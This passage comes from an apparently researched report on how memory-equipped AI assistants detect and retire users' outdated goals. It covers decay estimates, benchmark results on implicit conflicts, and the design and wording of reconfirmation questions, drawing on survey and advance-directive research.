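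A user's silence about a goal is stronger evidence that she has dropped it if she would otherwise mention it often. If she used to ask for a running plan every week and stopped in August, the assistant has a good reason to doubt (A). Some goals normally come up more often than others, and this also varies between users.

The rate of decay matters more than either of these adjustments, and for most kinds of goal it is a guess. The belief in (B) depends heavily on the assumed half-life:

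| Assumed half-life of (B) | Belief after 11 months | Belief after the fine-dining request |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| 12 months | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| 24 months | 0.73 | 0.52 |

With a half-life of 24 months, the assistant should still suggest a meal for her to cook after her request. With a half-life of 6 months, it should have stopped relying on the goal before she asked.

An assistant could adjust the half-life for each user as it learns when her goals end. One standard method treats the average rate as if it came from earlier observations. For example, it can treat a half-life of 12 months as two goals ending in 34.6 months of observation. Suppose the assistant has since followed this user's savings goals for a combined 30 months and seen four of them end. Its new estimate is (2 + 4) / (34.6 + 30), or 0.093 a month, which gives a half-life of about 7.5 months. The belief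 in (B) after 11 months would then be 0.36 instead of 0.53. The method undercounts changes if users drop goals without saying so. It would also take years to learn much about long-lasting goals such as a diet.

### When the assistant confirms its own record

If an assistant scores recency by last use, as *ElephantBroker* does, retrieving a stale goal can make it look current. For example, if the assistant retrieves (B) once a week and the decay rate λ is 0.01 a day, the recency part of (B)'s score never falls below 0.93.

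*CAMeR* (2026) describes a system in which use has an even stronger effect. In each round of conversation, the system multiplies every entry's weight by 0.99 and adds 0.2 to the entries that match the question, up to a maximum of 1. An entry that starts at zero reaches 0.98 after five matches in a row. The system ranks entries by weight times similarity, so an entry with a weight of 0.98 and a similarity of 0.3 ranks above one with a weight of 0.2 and a similarity of 0.9. Five questions about dinner could raise (B) to almost full weight, whether or not the user is still saving.

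The idea comes from human memory, where recalling something makes it easier to recall again. *Towards the "Digital Me"* (2025) cites this effect and scores both the time since an entry's last recall and the time since its creation, so frequent use can't make an old entry look entirely new. This is an improvement, but the combined score still rises with use, and how often an assistant recalls a goal has little to do with whether the user still has it.

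A second loop involves the user's behaviour. The assistant suggests a meal to cook at home because of (B), the user cooks it, and the assistant takes this as a sign that she is still saving. But people often follow a suggestion because it is convenient. Suppose that without a suggestion, someone who is saving cooks on 70% of evenings and someone who isn't saving cooks on 30%. With a suggestion and a recipe, the figures might be 80% and 70%. An evening of cooking then multiplies the odds that she is saving by 1.14 instead of 2.33.

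If the assistant ignores its own influence and uses a ratio of 2.33, five evenings of cooking raise its belief in (B) from 0.53 to 0.99. If it uses the correct ratio and treats the evenings as independent, its belief rises only to 0.69. At 0.99 the assistant would have little reason to suggest a restaurant or ask whether she is still saving, so it might never find out that it was wrong.

Judging entries by results doesn't break this loop. *When to Forget* (2026) proposes counting how often using an entry coincides with a successful outcome, and rechecking entries whose success rate falls. This would catch an outdated goal that annoys the user. But if she politely accepts the recipes, each one counts as a success for (B).

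The simplest protection is to update the date of last confirmation only when the user says something that supports the goal. In their replay of real conversations, Hossain and colleagues counted only what came from the user as evidence. But their participants had talked to an assistant with no memory of them, so we can't tell from these conversations how well the rule works after an assistant has steered someone for months. The user may also repeat the assistant's words. If she pastes the assistant's meal plan back into the chat and asks for a shopping list, her message will contain the phrase "budget meals to save for your deposit", which the assistant wrote.

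A designer can also record which suggestions depended on a stored goal. CAPTURE does something similar to check its explanations. It produces an answer again without a given entry and measures how much worse the result is. If the assistant would have suggested the lentil stew without (B), her cooking it is ordinary evidence about her habits, but if it suggested the stew only because of (B), her cooking it should count for very little. The assistant could also sometimes suggest a restaurant alongside the recipe. If she keeps choosing the recipe, the assistant has better reason to believe that she is still saving.

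## Noticing from later conversations that a goal no longer holds

Users seldom start a conversation to say that a goal no longer holds. They are more likely to mention an injury, a new job or a new house while asking about something else. An assistant that notices these remarks can stop applying a goal months before its review date, but it has to infer what they mean for the goal.

### Explicit and implicit conflict

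In an explicit conflict, the user says that the old goal is over or corrects it, as in "I'm not doing the marathon any more". In an implicit conflict, a later remark makes a stored goal invalid without mentioning or denying it. *STALE* defines implicit conflict by two conditions. Let *v* be something the assistant believes because of an earlier message, *m* a later message, and K general knowledge about the world. The first condition is

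m ⊨<sub>K</sub> ¬v

which means that *m*, together with general knowledge, implies that *v* no longer holds. The second is that no message since the earlier one, including *m*, says so outright.

For goals, "implies" has to mean "makes very unlikely", since a torn ligament in August doesn't logically rule out a marathon in October.

Implicit conflicts come in two types. In a co-referential conflict, both remarks are about the same attribute of the user. Suppose she had asked in June what to eat before "my half marathon on 18 October". She can't run two races on one day, so the half marathon has presumably replaced the full one in entry (A), although she never said so.

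In a propagated conflict, a change in one attribute affects another. The torn ligament is a fact about her health, and it undermines (A) only because training for a marathon depends on being able to run. She doesn't mention that link, so the assistant has to infer it. *STALE* uses a very similar main example, in which a user who cycles to work breaks a leg playing basketball and later wants help planning the commute.

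### Three ways of asking about a change

The benchmark has 400 scenarios, 200 of each type. Each scenario contains an old statement and a later one that undercuts it. Language models wrote the scenarios, and the researchers checked and edited them. The researchers put each statement into a short conversation and hid the two conversations among 48 others on unrelated subjects. The whole history is about 150,000 tokens (words and word fragments), roughly the length of a 400-page book.

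The model then answers three kinds of question. For (A), in September, they might be:

- **A direct question:** "Is the user still training for the marathon?"
- **A question built on the old state:** "Since the user is running a marathon next month, which shoes should she buy?"
- **An ordinary request:** "What exercise should I do this week?"

To pass the third, the model has to give advice that fits the new state, and vague advice fails. The table gives the percentage of answers that passed, with co-referential conflicts first and propagated ones second.

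| System | Direct question | Built on the old state | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| LightMem, a memory system using GPT-4o-mini | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |

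Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 55.2% overall. When asked directly, it recognised 92% of the co-referential changes. When the question was worded as if the old state still held, it rejected that premise in only 30% of cases. These models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better.

For a goal like (A), the most relevant figure is probably the 55% on ordinary requests after a propagated change, because people normally ask for help without first asking what the assistant believes. The true figure may be higher, because another model graded the answers and was sometimes stricter than people. The researchers compared its grades with human ones on 240 answers. On ordinary requests, the model never passed an answer that people had failed, but it failed one in six that people had passed. If that rate held for all the ordinary requests, 55% would become about 66%.

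Low scores on questions that assume the user's old state still holds matter less for goals than they seem to. In the benchmark, these questions refer to "the user" and come from someone who apparently doesn't know about the change. In a real conversation, the user herself usually asks. If she asks about shoes for the marathon three weeks after tearing a ligament, her question is good evidence that she still hopes to run it or has moved her entry to another race. The assistant should mention the injury, but it would be wrong to tell her that she is no longer training.

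The scenarios cover 103 attributes, from home town to sleep, and long-term goals and financial targets are only a few of them. The main results don't show separately how the models did on goals.

### Retrieving the new evidence and answering from the old

Systems often fail this test even after retrieving the new evidence. *STALE* reports that LightMem retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of direct questions but still answered 56% of those incorrectly. For ordinary requests, it retrieved the new evidence in 67.8% of cases and got 79% of those wrong.

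LightMem could also have fixed the problem earlier, when it stored the new evidence. At that point it looked up the three most closely related entries, which included the outdated one in 60.5% of cases. It classified only 3.3% of those outdated entries as needing an update, or about 2% of all cases. Otherwise, both versions stayed in memory, and the wording of a question could affect which one LightMem followed. In one scenario, a user who used to see friends twice a week starts night shifts that leave one free evening. When the user asked about committing to two evenings a week, LightMem correctly advised against it. But when the user asked it to schedule the two usual meetups, its answer failed the test, even though it mentioned the night shifts.

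Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, measured the effect of an outdated entry more directly. They gave a model four numbered statements, told it that higher numbers were newer, and asked a question that the newest relevant statement answered. Two models answered all 74 questions correctly when the other three statements were unrelated. When the researchers replaced one unrelated statement with an outdated version of the fact, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and every error was the outdated answer.

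These conflicts were explicit, so even when a user plainly states a change, the model may not follow it while the old entry is still there. The effect may be smaller for a user's goals. The test used invented updates to familiar facts, such as a new author for *The Marriage of Figaro*, so the model often already knew the outdated answer from training. It has no such prior knowledge of whether a particular user is running a marathon. The gap between the two models suggests that better models are less affected by outdated entries, but filtering out ended goals is still safer.

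### Preferences that change without an announcement

HorizonBench, for which Li and colleagues ran their 13-week survey of preferences, tests a harder kind of inference. It simulates six months of conversations for each of 360 invented users. A life event changes some of a user's preferences, and the user mentions the event without stating the new preference. In one example, a user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and then prefers direct frameworks. The model has to choose which of five replies suits the user now. If the preference has changed, one of the wrong replies usually fits the old preference.

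There are 4,245 questions, and 59% of them are about preferences that have changed. Li and colleagues tested 25 models, with these results:

| Company | Questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 (52.8), 3.7 Sonnet (47.8), Opus 4 (45.1), Sonnet 4.5 (34.0), 3.5 Haiku (32.5), Sonnet 4 (32.2), 3.5 Sonnet (29.8), Haiku 4.5 (23.0) |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro (41.2), 3 Pro (40.9), 3 Flash (25.8), 2.0 Flash (24.7), 2.5 Pro (22.8), 2.0 Flash-Lite (20.9), 2.5 Flash-Lite (19.5), 2.5 Flash (15.7), 3.1 Flash-Lite (15.1) |
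| OpenAI | GPT-4o (24.6), GPT-4.1 (19.5), o3 (16.5), o1 (16.0), o4-mini (15.3), o3-mini (14.9), GPT-5 (13.5), GPT-5 mini (12.5) |

Ten models scored below the 20% expected from random guessing. This is possible because the researchers kept only questions that five other runs, made without the history, had all answered incorrectly. A model that guesses the way those runs did will do worse than chance. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how often an assistant would make mistakes in ordinary use.

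The evidence that models stick to old preferences is weaker than the headline result suggests. If models chose evenly among the four wrong replies, the outdated reply would make up 25% of wrong answers. All 25 models exceeded that figure, but the average was only 29.2%. The share also depended heavily on which model had written the conversations. It was 38.2% for those written by OpenAI's o3, 25.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote more than half of the questions. The models also did almost as badly on preferences that had never changed (27.9% correct, against 25.1% for changed ones), so most of the difficulty doesn't come from the change. On a separate set of questions with a less strict filter, however, the outdated reply made up 54.3% of wrong answers.

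A smaller experiment with two newer models gives clearer evidence. For 200 questions about changed preferences, Li and colleagues cut the history down to the relevant conversations. GPT-6 Astra got 27.0% right and Gemini 4 Argon 58.0%, no better than with the full history. When the researchers added one sentence in which the user stated the change, accuracy rose by 22 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon. Both versions included all the relevant conversations, so the models had failed to infer the new preference from the event.

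Even when the change was stated, GPT-6 Astra got only about half of the questions right. Some of the remaining errors may have occurred because the model also had to work out which preference each question depended on.

Three people tried to infer these changes for 60 of the questions by reading the user's remarks about the event and picking the new preference from the five options. The majority's choice matched the intended answer on 86.7% of these questions. But the three knew the old preference and which attribute to consider, and the task may have led them to expect a change. In real life, people will often keep their old preference, as they did after most of the planned events in the 13-week survey.

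Searching the history doesn't solve the problem either. A search for words from the question retrieved the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of the questions, while a random selection of the same size would have retrieved it for 22.1%. The question "How can I stay active over the holidays?" has almost no words in common with the user's earlier message about a torn ligament. By the time she asks, it may be too late to look for the connection, which is a good reason to look for it earlier, in August.

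### Deciding what to change when the news arrives

CUPMEM, a prototype from the researchers behind *STALE*, makes this decision when it stores new information. If the user mentions her torn ligament in August, it would go through these steps:

1. A model picks out the part of the conversation that describes her present situation and files it under one of 33 headings, here a limit on her mobility.
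2. The system looks for older entries that the news could affect. It checks the same area of her life, then other areas that the model thinks could be involved, such as her routines and goals, and finally a limited number of entries from anywhere else.
3. For each of these entries, the model decides whether to keep it, mark it as stale, replace it, or mark the current state as unknown.
4. When she next asks a question, the system answers from the active entries. It treats stale ones as history and doesn't assume an old state where the current one is unknown.

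The assistant could sensibly mark (A) "unknown", because it can tell that the old training plan is unsafe but not whether she has given up marathons, postponed this one or taken up swimming. It should keep (B), (C) and (D).

CUPMEM raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score on the benchmark from 8.7% to 68.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, scored 55.2%. But the gain was uneven. CUPMEM passed about 90% of the direct questions and more than 75% of the questions that assumed the old state. On ordinary requests, it passed 32% after co-referential changes and 43% after propagated ones, compared with 71% and 55% for Gemini. A better base model might help, since the system still has to work out which entries are relevant to a request that mentions none of them.

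The benchmark also favours a system that is quick to declare old entries out of date, because the old state has ended in all 400 scenarios. A system that declared every old entry out of date would pass every direct question and every question built on the old state, without understanding any of the conversations. It would do much worse on ordinary requests, where it needs to know what is true now. CUPMEM's pattern of scores doesn't prove that it retires too many entries, but this benchmark couldn't reveal that problem if it existed.

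CUPMEM cost about $0.37 per scenario, or less than a cent for each of the 50 conversations. Its fixed list of headings may be a bigger limitation than the cost. The headings include short-term goals and the user's main current focus, but a wish like (D), for blunt criticism of one novel, doesn't fit neatly under any of them.

### Following recorded dependencies

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, start from links that the system already has. Each link connects an entry to another that it supports or that uses it. When new evidence replaces an entry, the system follows the links and changes the status of everything that depended on that entry.

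| Status | Meaning | Example after the injury |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Still current | (C) Eats no meat |
| Needs verification | Depends on something that has changed | (A) Training for a marathon |
| Historical only | Mainly useful for questions about the past | The weekly running plan based on (A) |
| Superseded | New evidence has replaced it | Can run long distances |

In this example, "can run long distances" supports (A), and the running plan uses (A). If two chains of links reach the same entry, the entry gets whichever status is further down the table. The system keeps the original text of every entry, so it can still answer questions about the past.

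"Needs verification" is the right status for the marathon goal. Using the links also avoids flagging entries that merely look similar. A note that the user is helping her sister train for a marathon would closely match (A) in a search, but it stays active because it doesn't depend on the user's own knee.

Wang and colleagues tested PACMI on 100 small cases with 300 questions. It made 3 errors, and the best alternative made 29. The whole difference came from questions built on an outdated assumption. Before answering, PACMI compares the question with the superseded entries and warns the answering model if the question relies on one. This check reduced errors on the 100 questions of this kind from 50 to 3.

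Spreading the change along the links had a less certain effect. Without it, errors rose from 3 to 11, which could be chance (p = 0.057). Each case had only six memories, and the answering model usually received the new evidence regardless of the memories' status. The links might matter more for a user with hundreds of memories.

The test also gave PACMI the links in advance, so it didn't measure whether a system can find them in a user's conversations. The "depends on" field in a goal's record could supply some links, but not the dependencies that nobody thought of in January. CUPMEM can catch these because it looks for affected entries after new information arrives, but it relies on a model's guess each time. A designer could combine the two methods by following recorded links first, then marking anything found by guesswork as needing verification.

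Training can also improve how models handle updates. Researchers used reinforcement learning to reward a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, for answering with the current value of a fact and to penalize it for giving outdated ones. Its accuracy on real conversations it hadn't seen rose from 9.0% to 16.7%, which is still low, and the result comes from a single training run.

### ChatGPT's "dreaming"

ChatGPT's background process, "dreaming", is the best-known attempt to keep memories current in a product people use. It draws on many conversations at once, so in principle it could connect a torn ligament mentioned in August with a marathon goal set in January. According to OpenAI, it also revises memories as time passes, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip.

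OpenAI tests whether ChatGPT's memory recalls useful facts, follows preferences, and stays current. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that the score for staying current, called freshness, rose from 52.2% with the 2025 system to 75.1% with the version released in June 2026. The score for recalling facts rose from 67.9% to 82.8% between the same versions.

Even in OpenAI's tests of its own product, a quarter of the freshness cases failed, for a score of 75.1%. The company describes staying current as accounting for the passage of time, and its examples are a trip that ends and a birthday party whose date passes. A system can handle both by comparing a memory with the calendar. To doubt (A) in August, it has to understand what a torn ligament means for a runner, which neither example requires. The score is therefore weak evidence of how well the product detects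 implicit conflict.

The score for following preferences, which rose from 31.4% to 71.3%, helps detect whether ChatGPT forgets too much. In OpenAI's example, a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas should get vegetarian ones. A system that had wrongly dropped the diet would fail this test, but so would one that remembered the diet and ignored it, so the score can't be used to tell how often ChatGPT drops a preference that still holds.

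Rewriting a memory can also destroy information. Wang and colleagues tested a simple system in which a model overwrote old memories with new ones, and the system answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly. The Singapore example avoids this loss by putting the trip in the past tense.

Users can correct the result themselves. The Decoder describes a summary page where they can mark an entry with "Make a correction" or "Don't mention this again". The second option is ambiguous when the entry is a goal. A runner who chooses it for her goal of running a marathon may have given up, or she may still hope to run one and be tired of hearing about it.

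### Retiring a goal that still holds

An assistant that looks for hidden conflicts will sometimes find one that isn't there. It may misread the event, for instance by taking "My sister's torn a knee ligament, what can she do to recover?" as a reason to doubt (A). It may exaggerate the event's effect, for instance by treating a mild sprain as the end of the season. Or it may follow a chain of plausible steps too far, from a torn ligament to no marathon to no interest in keeping fit. If each of three steps has an 80% chance of being right given the ones before it, the chance that all three are right is only 51%.

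How often such mistakes happen depends on the goal as well as the model. Suppose a model marks a goal as ended in 80% of cases where an event has ended it and in 10% of cases where it hasn't. Given the chance that the knee injury ended each goal, Bayes' rule gives the share of "ended" decisions that are correct. The model's rates and the chances for each goal are invented.

| Entry | Chance that the injury ended it | Share of "ended" decisions that are correct |
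|---|---|---|
| (A) Training for a marathon | 95% | 99% |
| (B) Saving by eating out less | 10% | 47% |
| (C) Eats no meat | 1% | 7% |

The same model is almost always right when it retires the marathon goal but wrong more than half the time when it retires the savings goal. If it checked every stored goal whenever the user mentioned an injury, it would wrongly retire about five out of 50 unrelated goals each time. Checking only the goals with a plausible link to the event would prevent most of these mistakes.

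The benchmarks offer little help in measuring whether a model treats a goal as outdated when it still holds. In every *STALE* scenario, the old state has ended. Wang and colleagues note that their cases contain no linked entries that should stay active, so the cases can't test whether a model applies a change too widely. HorizonBench does include unchanged preferences, and a model that assumed every preference had changed would lose points on them.

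An assistant can often put off deciding whether a goal still holds for a while. If the user asks in September what exercise to do, the answer depends on her injured knee, whether or not she still wants to run a marathon some day. The assistant can suggest exercise that suits the injury, stop offering running plans and leave the goal marked as unknown. It needs to know whether she still wants to run a marathon only when the answer depends on it, for example if she asks which races to enter next year.

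The new information can go out of date too. Someone who tears a ligament in August may be running again by the following summer, but an assistant that stored "can't run" without an expiry condition will still treat the injury as current. *STALE* dates each question to a time when the new state would still apply, so its results don't show whether a system notices a recovery. When the injury entry expires, the assistant should reconsider the goals it set aside because of the injury, without assuming that the user has taken them up again.

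## Asking the user to reconfirm

An assistant that can't tell whether a goal still holds can ask the user. She knows what she wants now much better than she can predict what she will want next year. But every question interrupts her, and if the assistant asks too often, she will probably stop reading the questions. It should ask only when a wrong guess would do more harm than the interruption.

### When a question is worth the interruption

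Let *p* be the chance that a goal still holds. Suppose that acting on a stale goal costs 10, ignoring a goal that still holds costs 4, and asking costs 1. The units are arbitrary. If the assistant acts on the goal, its expected cost is 10(1 − p), because the goal is stale with probability 1 − p. If it ignores the goal, its expected cost is 4p. Without a question, it would choose the cheaper of the two. If we assume that the user answers correctly, asking pays when

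min(10(1 − p), 4p) > 1

The loss from acting exceeds 1 when *p* is below 0.9, and the loss from ignoring exceeds 1 when *p* is above 0.25. So the assistant should ask when *p* is between 0.25 and 0.9.

| Entry | p | Cost of acting | Cost of ignoring | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A) Marathon, just after the injury | 0.04 | 9.6 | 0.2 | Ignore |
| (B) Eating out less, before the restaurant request | 0.53 | 4.7 | 2.1 | Ask |
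| (B) After the restaurant request | 0.31 | 6.9 | 1.2 | Ask, but only just |
| (C) Eats no meat | 0.94 | 0.6 | 3.8 | Act |

The value of 0.53 for (B) depends on a guessed half-life of 12 months. A half-life of 6 months would make *p* 0.28, and one of 24 months would make it 0.73, but the assistant should still ask in either case.

If *S* is the harm from acting on a goal the user has dropped, *L* is the harm from ignoring a goal the user still has, and *Q* is the harm from interrupting the user to ask, then asking is the best choice when the probability that the user still has the goal is between Q/L and 1 − Q/S. The assistant has to guess these three values as well as the probability.

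| S | L | Q | Ask when p is between | (B) at 0.53 | (C) at 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 and 0.90 | Ask | Act |
| 10 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.125 and 0.95 | Ask | Ask |
| 10 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 and 0.80 | Ask | Act |
| 10 | 4 | 3 | Never | Ignore | Act |
| 20 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 and 0.95 | Ask | Ask |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 and 0.50 | Act | Act |

With the original losses of 10 and 4, asking is never worthwhile if it carries a loss of 3, because the expected loss from guessing is at most 2.86, which occurs when *p* is about 0.71.

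The penalties for following a stale entry and for dropping a live one should vary by goal. For (C), following a stale entry does little harm, because the user will notice and correct it, and dropping a live one is worse. With penalties of 2 and 10, the range for asking is 0.10 to 0.50, so the assistant should keep following the diet without asking until she is as likely as not to have given it up.

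Mistakes about (B) are harder for her to see. If the assistant leaves out restaurants because of an old savings goal, she may never notice they are missing, and the same mistake can affect many answers. If one question settles five later answers, each wrong guess does five times as much harm, and the original range widens to between 0.05 and 0.98.

Sometimes the assistant can avoid asking by giving an answer that works either way, as with the ideas for Friday's dinner. But if she wants a household budget for 2027, it has to find out whether she is still saving for a deposit.

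### When to ask

A fixed schedule is the easiest to build, and it catches goals that the user never brings up. But a user with 50 stored goals and a six-month schedule would get 100 questions a year, about two a week, and many would concern goals that no longer affect anything she asks for. She would probably answer "yes" to most of them and could learn to click without reading. If the tenth question in a month annoys her twice as much as the first, *Q* rises from 1 to 2 and the range for asking shrinks to between 0.50 and 0.80. A designer can roughly estimate this annoyance by counting how often users dismiss a question without answering.

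Questions asked after a life event make better use of the user's patience, because a single event can affect several goals. But the user's first answer may not last. When interviewed about two weeks after a hospital stay, 88 Americans over 65 wanted less life-sustaining treatment than at their previous yearly interview. By the next yearly interview, several months after the stay, their wishes had nearly returned to the earlier level. So just after the knee injury, the assistant only needs to ask, "Shall I leave out running plans for now?" It can ask about marathons in general later.

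The assistant can also wait to ask until just before a goal would affect an answer. This usually seems the best time, because a stale goal that affects nothing does no harm. However, the question delays something the user wants done, and her situation may influence her answer. Someone who is hungry and looking at restaurants may say she no longer wants to save money when she only wants to make an exception for tonight. An assistant that works on its own, such as when planning and ordering a week's groceries, also has to ask before it starts, since the user may not be there to answer halfway through.

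A designer can combine these timings. The assistant marks a goal as doubtful when a review date arrives or a life event occurs, but asks about it only when an answer depends on that goal. The review of (B) came due in August, after the injury. If nothing the user asks for that autumn depends on her savings, the assistant can wait to ask until she wants the 2027 budget in December.

### How to word the question

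An assistant could check (B) in any of these ways:

- **A yes-or-no question:** "You're eating out less to save for a deposit. Is this still right?"
- **An open question:** "How much do you want to spend on eating out next year?"
- **A list:** all four stored goals, each with a ticked box, above a button marked "Save".

Survey researchers have a similar problem when they interview the same people year after year. They can remind people of their previous answer before asking about the present. Al Baghal (2016) says that people report change far less often when asked whether something is "still the same" than when asked about change.

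Asking "Is this still right?" produces fewer reports of change, but those reports can be more accurate. Someone whose job hasn't changed may describe it differently if asked to describe it again a year later, and the survey then records a change that never happened. Jäckle and Eckman tested several wordings and checked the answers against administrative records. Overall, the most accurate method was to remind people of their previous answer and ask, "Is that still the case?" This supports using the yes-or-no question, at least for facts that records can confirm.

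Asking the user to reconfirm works less well if the stored answer is wrong. *Dependent interviewing and sub-optimal responding* (Jäckle and Eggs, 2014) examined a survey that had read back incorrect records of welfare benefits to some people, a large proportion of whom confirmed them. Carelessness elsewhere in the survey didn't predict who would do this, so the problem isn't simply that some people don't pay attention. A goal is also vaguer than a benefit payment, which probably makes a wrong version easier to accept. If the assistant only inferred a goal, it should show the user her original words and ask whether it understood them.

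Leading questions may add to the problem by encouraging acquiescence, the tendency to say yes whatever the question. Conrad et al., in *Acquiescence in Cognitive Interviews*, found signs of this effect, especially among younger people and those with less education.

A few careless answers are enough to make a question worthless. Suppose that a share *a* of users whose savings goal is stale say "yes" anyway, and the assistant believes them. For (B), the expected cost of asking is then

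1 + 10 × 0.47 × a

Ignoring the goal gives a loss of 2.1, so asking is better only if *a* is below about 24%. If half of these users say "yes", asking gives a loss of 3.4. A "yes" would then raise the chance that the goal still holds only from 0.53 to 0.69, so the assistant shouldn't record the goal as certain.

A user can't agree by reflex to an open question, but it takes more effort to answer, and the assistant has to interpret the reply. The assistant can still check the reply against the old entry. In a Dutch survey of income, *Evaluating the Effect of Dependent Interviewing on the Quality of Measures* (Lugtig and Lensvelt-Mulders, 2014) found some risk to data quality when people saw their old answer first, and none when the interviewer used it only to check the new one. For the budget, the assistant could ask how much the user wants to spend on eating out, which it needs to know anyway.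 If she names a large amount, it can add, "In January you were cutting back to save for a deposit. Has that ended?"

The ticked list is the riskiest of the three because the user can confirm it without thinking. If she presses "Save" in December without reading it, all four entries, including the marathon, will look as if she confirmed them that day, and the assistant will rely on them more than it did before asking. If every box starts empty, the same careless click deletes the entry for her diet. It is safer to have no default and to give each entry a "still true" and a "no longer true" button. An entry she skips then keeps its old confirmation date.

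To check a single goal, the assistant could reasonably ask, "In January you were eating out less to save for a deposit. Are you still doing that, or has it changed?" This reminds the user what they said and when, and makes either answer equally easy to give.

### What happens when people are asked again about medical wishes

An advance directive records the medical treatment a person would want if they became unable to decide. Researchers have studied advance directives more closely than any other record of people's wishes, and they disagree about how stable those wishes are.

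*Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) found 24 studies with usable figures. In 17 of them, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies and reported that more than half of the patients changed their wishes in 10 of them.

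The reviews disagree partly because they counted changes differently. Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable if her answer changed even once, and patients in some studies were asked up to seven times. Across the 15 better studies, the share of patients who changed was 7 percentage points higher for each additional round of questions. Murali and colleagues take this as a sign that wishes are highly dynamic, but random variation in answers could produce the same pattern. If each repeat answer had a 15% chance of differing by accident, 15% of patients would seem to change after one repeat and 62% after six.

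Studies that ask only twice can find much more agreement, even over long periods. Physician's Weekly describes a panel of older Americans who answered questions about life-prolonging treatment in 2012 and again in 2018. Their answers matched in 86% of cases for severe disability and 76% for severe pain. Two interviews can't show whether people whose answers matched had changed their minds and then changed back in between.

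How the question is worded matters at least as much as how often it is asked. *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events* (van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues, 2018) followed Dutch people who already had an advance directive. Every year and a half, those who had been through a life event reported whether it had changed their wishes, and about 97 to 98% said their wishes were the same or stronger. These people belonged to associations with firm views on the end of life, so they may have been unusually settled. The wording may also have raised the figure, because they were reporting whether their wishes had changed instead of stating them afresh.

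People don't always notice when their own preferences change. In research described in the Los Angeles Times' *Study questions accuracy of our memory, living wills*, the psychologists Peter Ditto and Elizabeth Loftus asked 401 people over 65 which treatments they would want. A year later, about a third had changed their minds, and most of those believed they hadn't. This is a reason for an assistant to ask what the user wants now instead of whether she has changed. It should matter more for a taste such as (D), the wish for blunt criticism, which can change gradually without her noticing, than for a goal such as saving for a house, which she is unlikely to have dropped without knowing it.

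Doctors and lawyers commonly advise people to review a directive after events such as a diagnosis or a divorce. The evidence that such events change people's wishes is mixed. Auriemma and colleagues found no consistent link between changes in health and changes in preferences, but six studies in the later review did find a link. In the Dutch study, the death of a loved one was the only life event that still predicted changes to the document after adjusting for other factors, raising the odds by about 30%. It therefore makes sense to ask people after such an event whether their wishes have changed, rather than assume the answer.

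The Dutch figures also show that people edit documents for reasons other than a change of mind. In each period, 6 to 10% of the right-to-die association's members who had been through a life event altered their directive or wrote a new one, but fewer than 2% said their wishes had changed. Some may have wanted to name a new representative or state the same wish more firmly. Similarly, a user who rewrites a stored goal may only be tidying the wording, so an assistant shouldn't treat every edit as a new goal.

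Some of a person's wishes are also more stable than others. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks. The importance they gave to extending life was stable for 61% of them, while the importance they gave to each of five other aims, such as staying comfortable or independent, was stable for at least 80%. This is another reason to give each goal its own review date.

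These percentages don't transfer to goals like (B), because treatment wishes mostly concern situations the person has never been in, while a savings goal concerns what she does every week. Murali and colleagues' advice on timing is more useful. They recommend preparing patients and families to make decisions when they arise, and relying less on what the patient wrote down earlier. That is hard in medicine, because a directive takes effect when the patient can no longer answer. An assistant's user usually can answer, so the question of whether her earlier wish should bind her arises less often.

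### How often regulators want consent refreshed

Companies also have to ask again about consent to use personal data. British guidance sets no fixed time limit, but the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, recommends refreshing consent every two years if in doubt, according to the business guide *UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR)*. Companies should also refresh it when their purposes change, or when a child whose parents consented is old enough to decide.

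American rules can be stricter. JD Supra reports that the Federal Trade Commission told the company InMarket to refresh consent to precise location data every six months. It also reports that under California's privacy law, a company has to wait 12 months before asking someone who has opted out to reconsider. An assistant could sensibly adopt a similar waiting period. If the user says she has given up on the house, it shouldn't ask again a few weeks later whether she is sure.

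Consent law requires a statement or "a clear affirmative action", according to the definition quoted in the ICO's *What is valid consent?* GDPR Local's *What Is Valid Consent Under GDPR Requirements and Latest Updates* says that neither silence nor leaving a pre-ticked box unchanged is enough. By the same standard, a user who ignores a question about (B) hasn't reconfirmed it.

But confirming a goal takes more than getting valid consent. GDPR Local says that in April 2026 the UK Court of Appeal made the test for consent an objective one, based on what the person did and communicated. A careless click might pass that test without giving the assistant any evidence of whether she is saving. The two-year interval also can't serve as a review date for goals, because she may be happy for the assistant to remember her goals for ten years and still have dropped (B) in March.

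### Whether models ask when they should

Many assistants leave the decision to ask to the language model. Li, Yao and Zheng (2026), in *Remember, Verify, or Ask?*, a preprint from August, tested how well models make this choice with a benchmark called the Memory–Clarification Boundary. The model sees an earlier remark, a possible memory based on it, and a later situation in which the memory might be used. It then chooses one of four actions:

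| Action | When it is right | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Store | The user stated a lasting preference or fact | "I always prefer dark mode" |
| Use once | The remark covers one task or period | "Use APA for this report" |
| Check a source | The world may have changed | A restaurant that was open one night last month |
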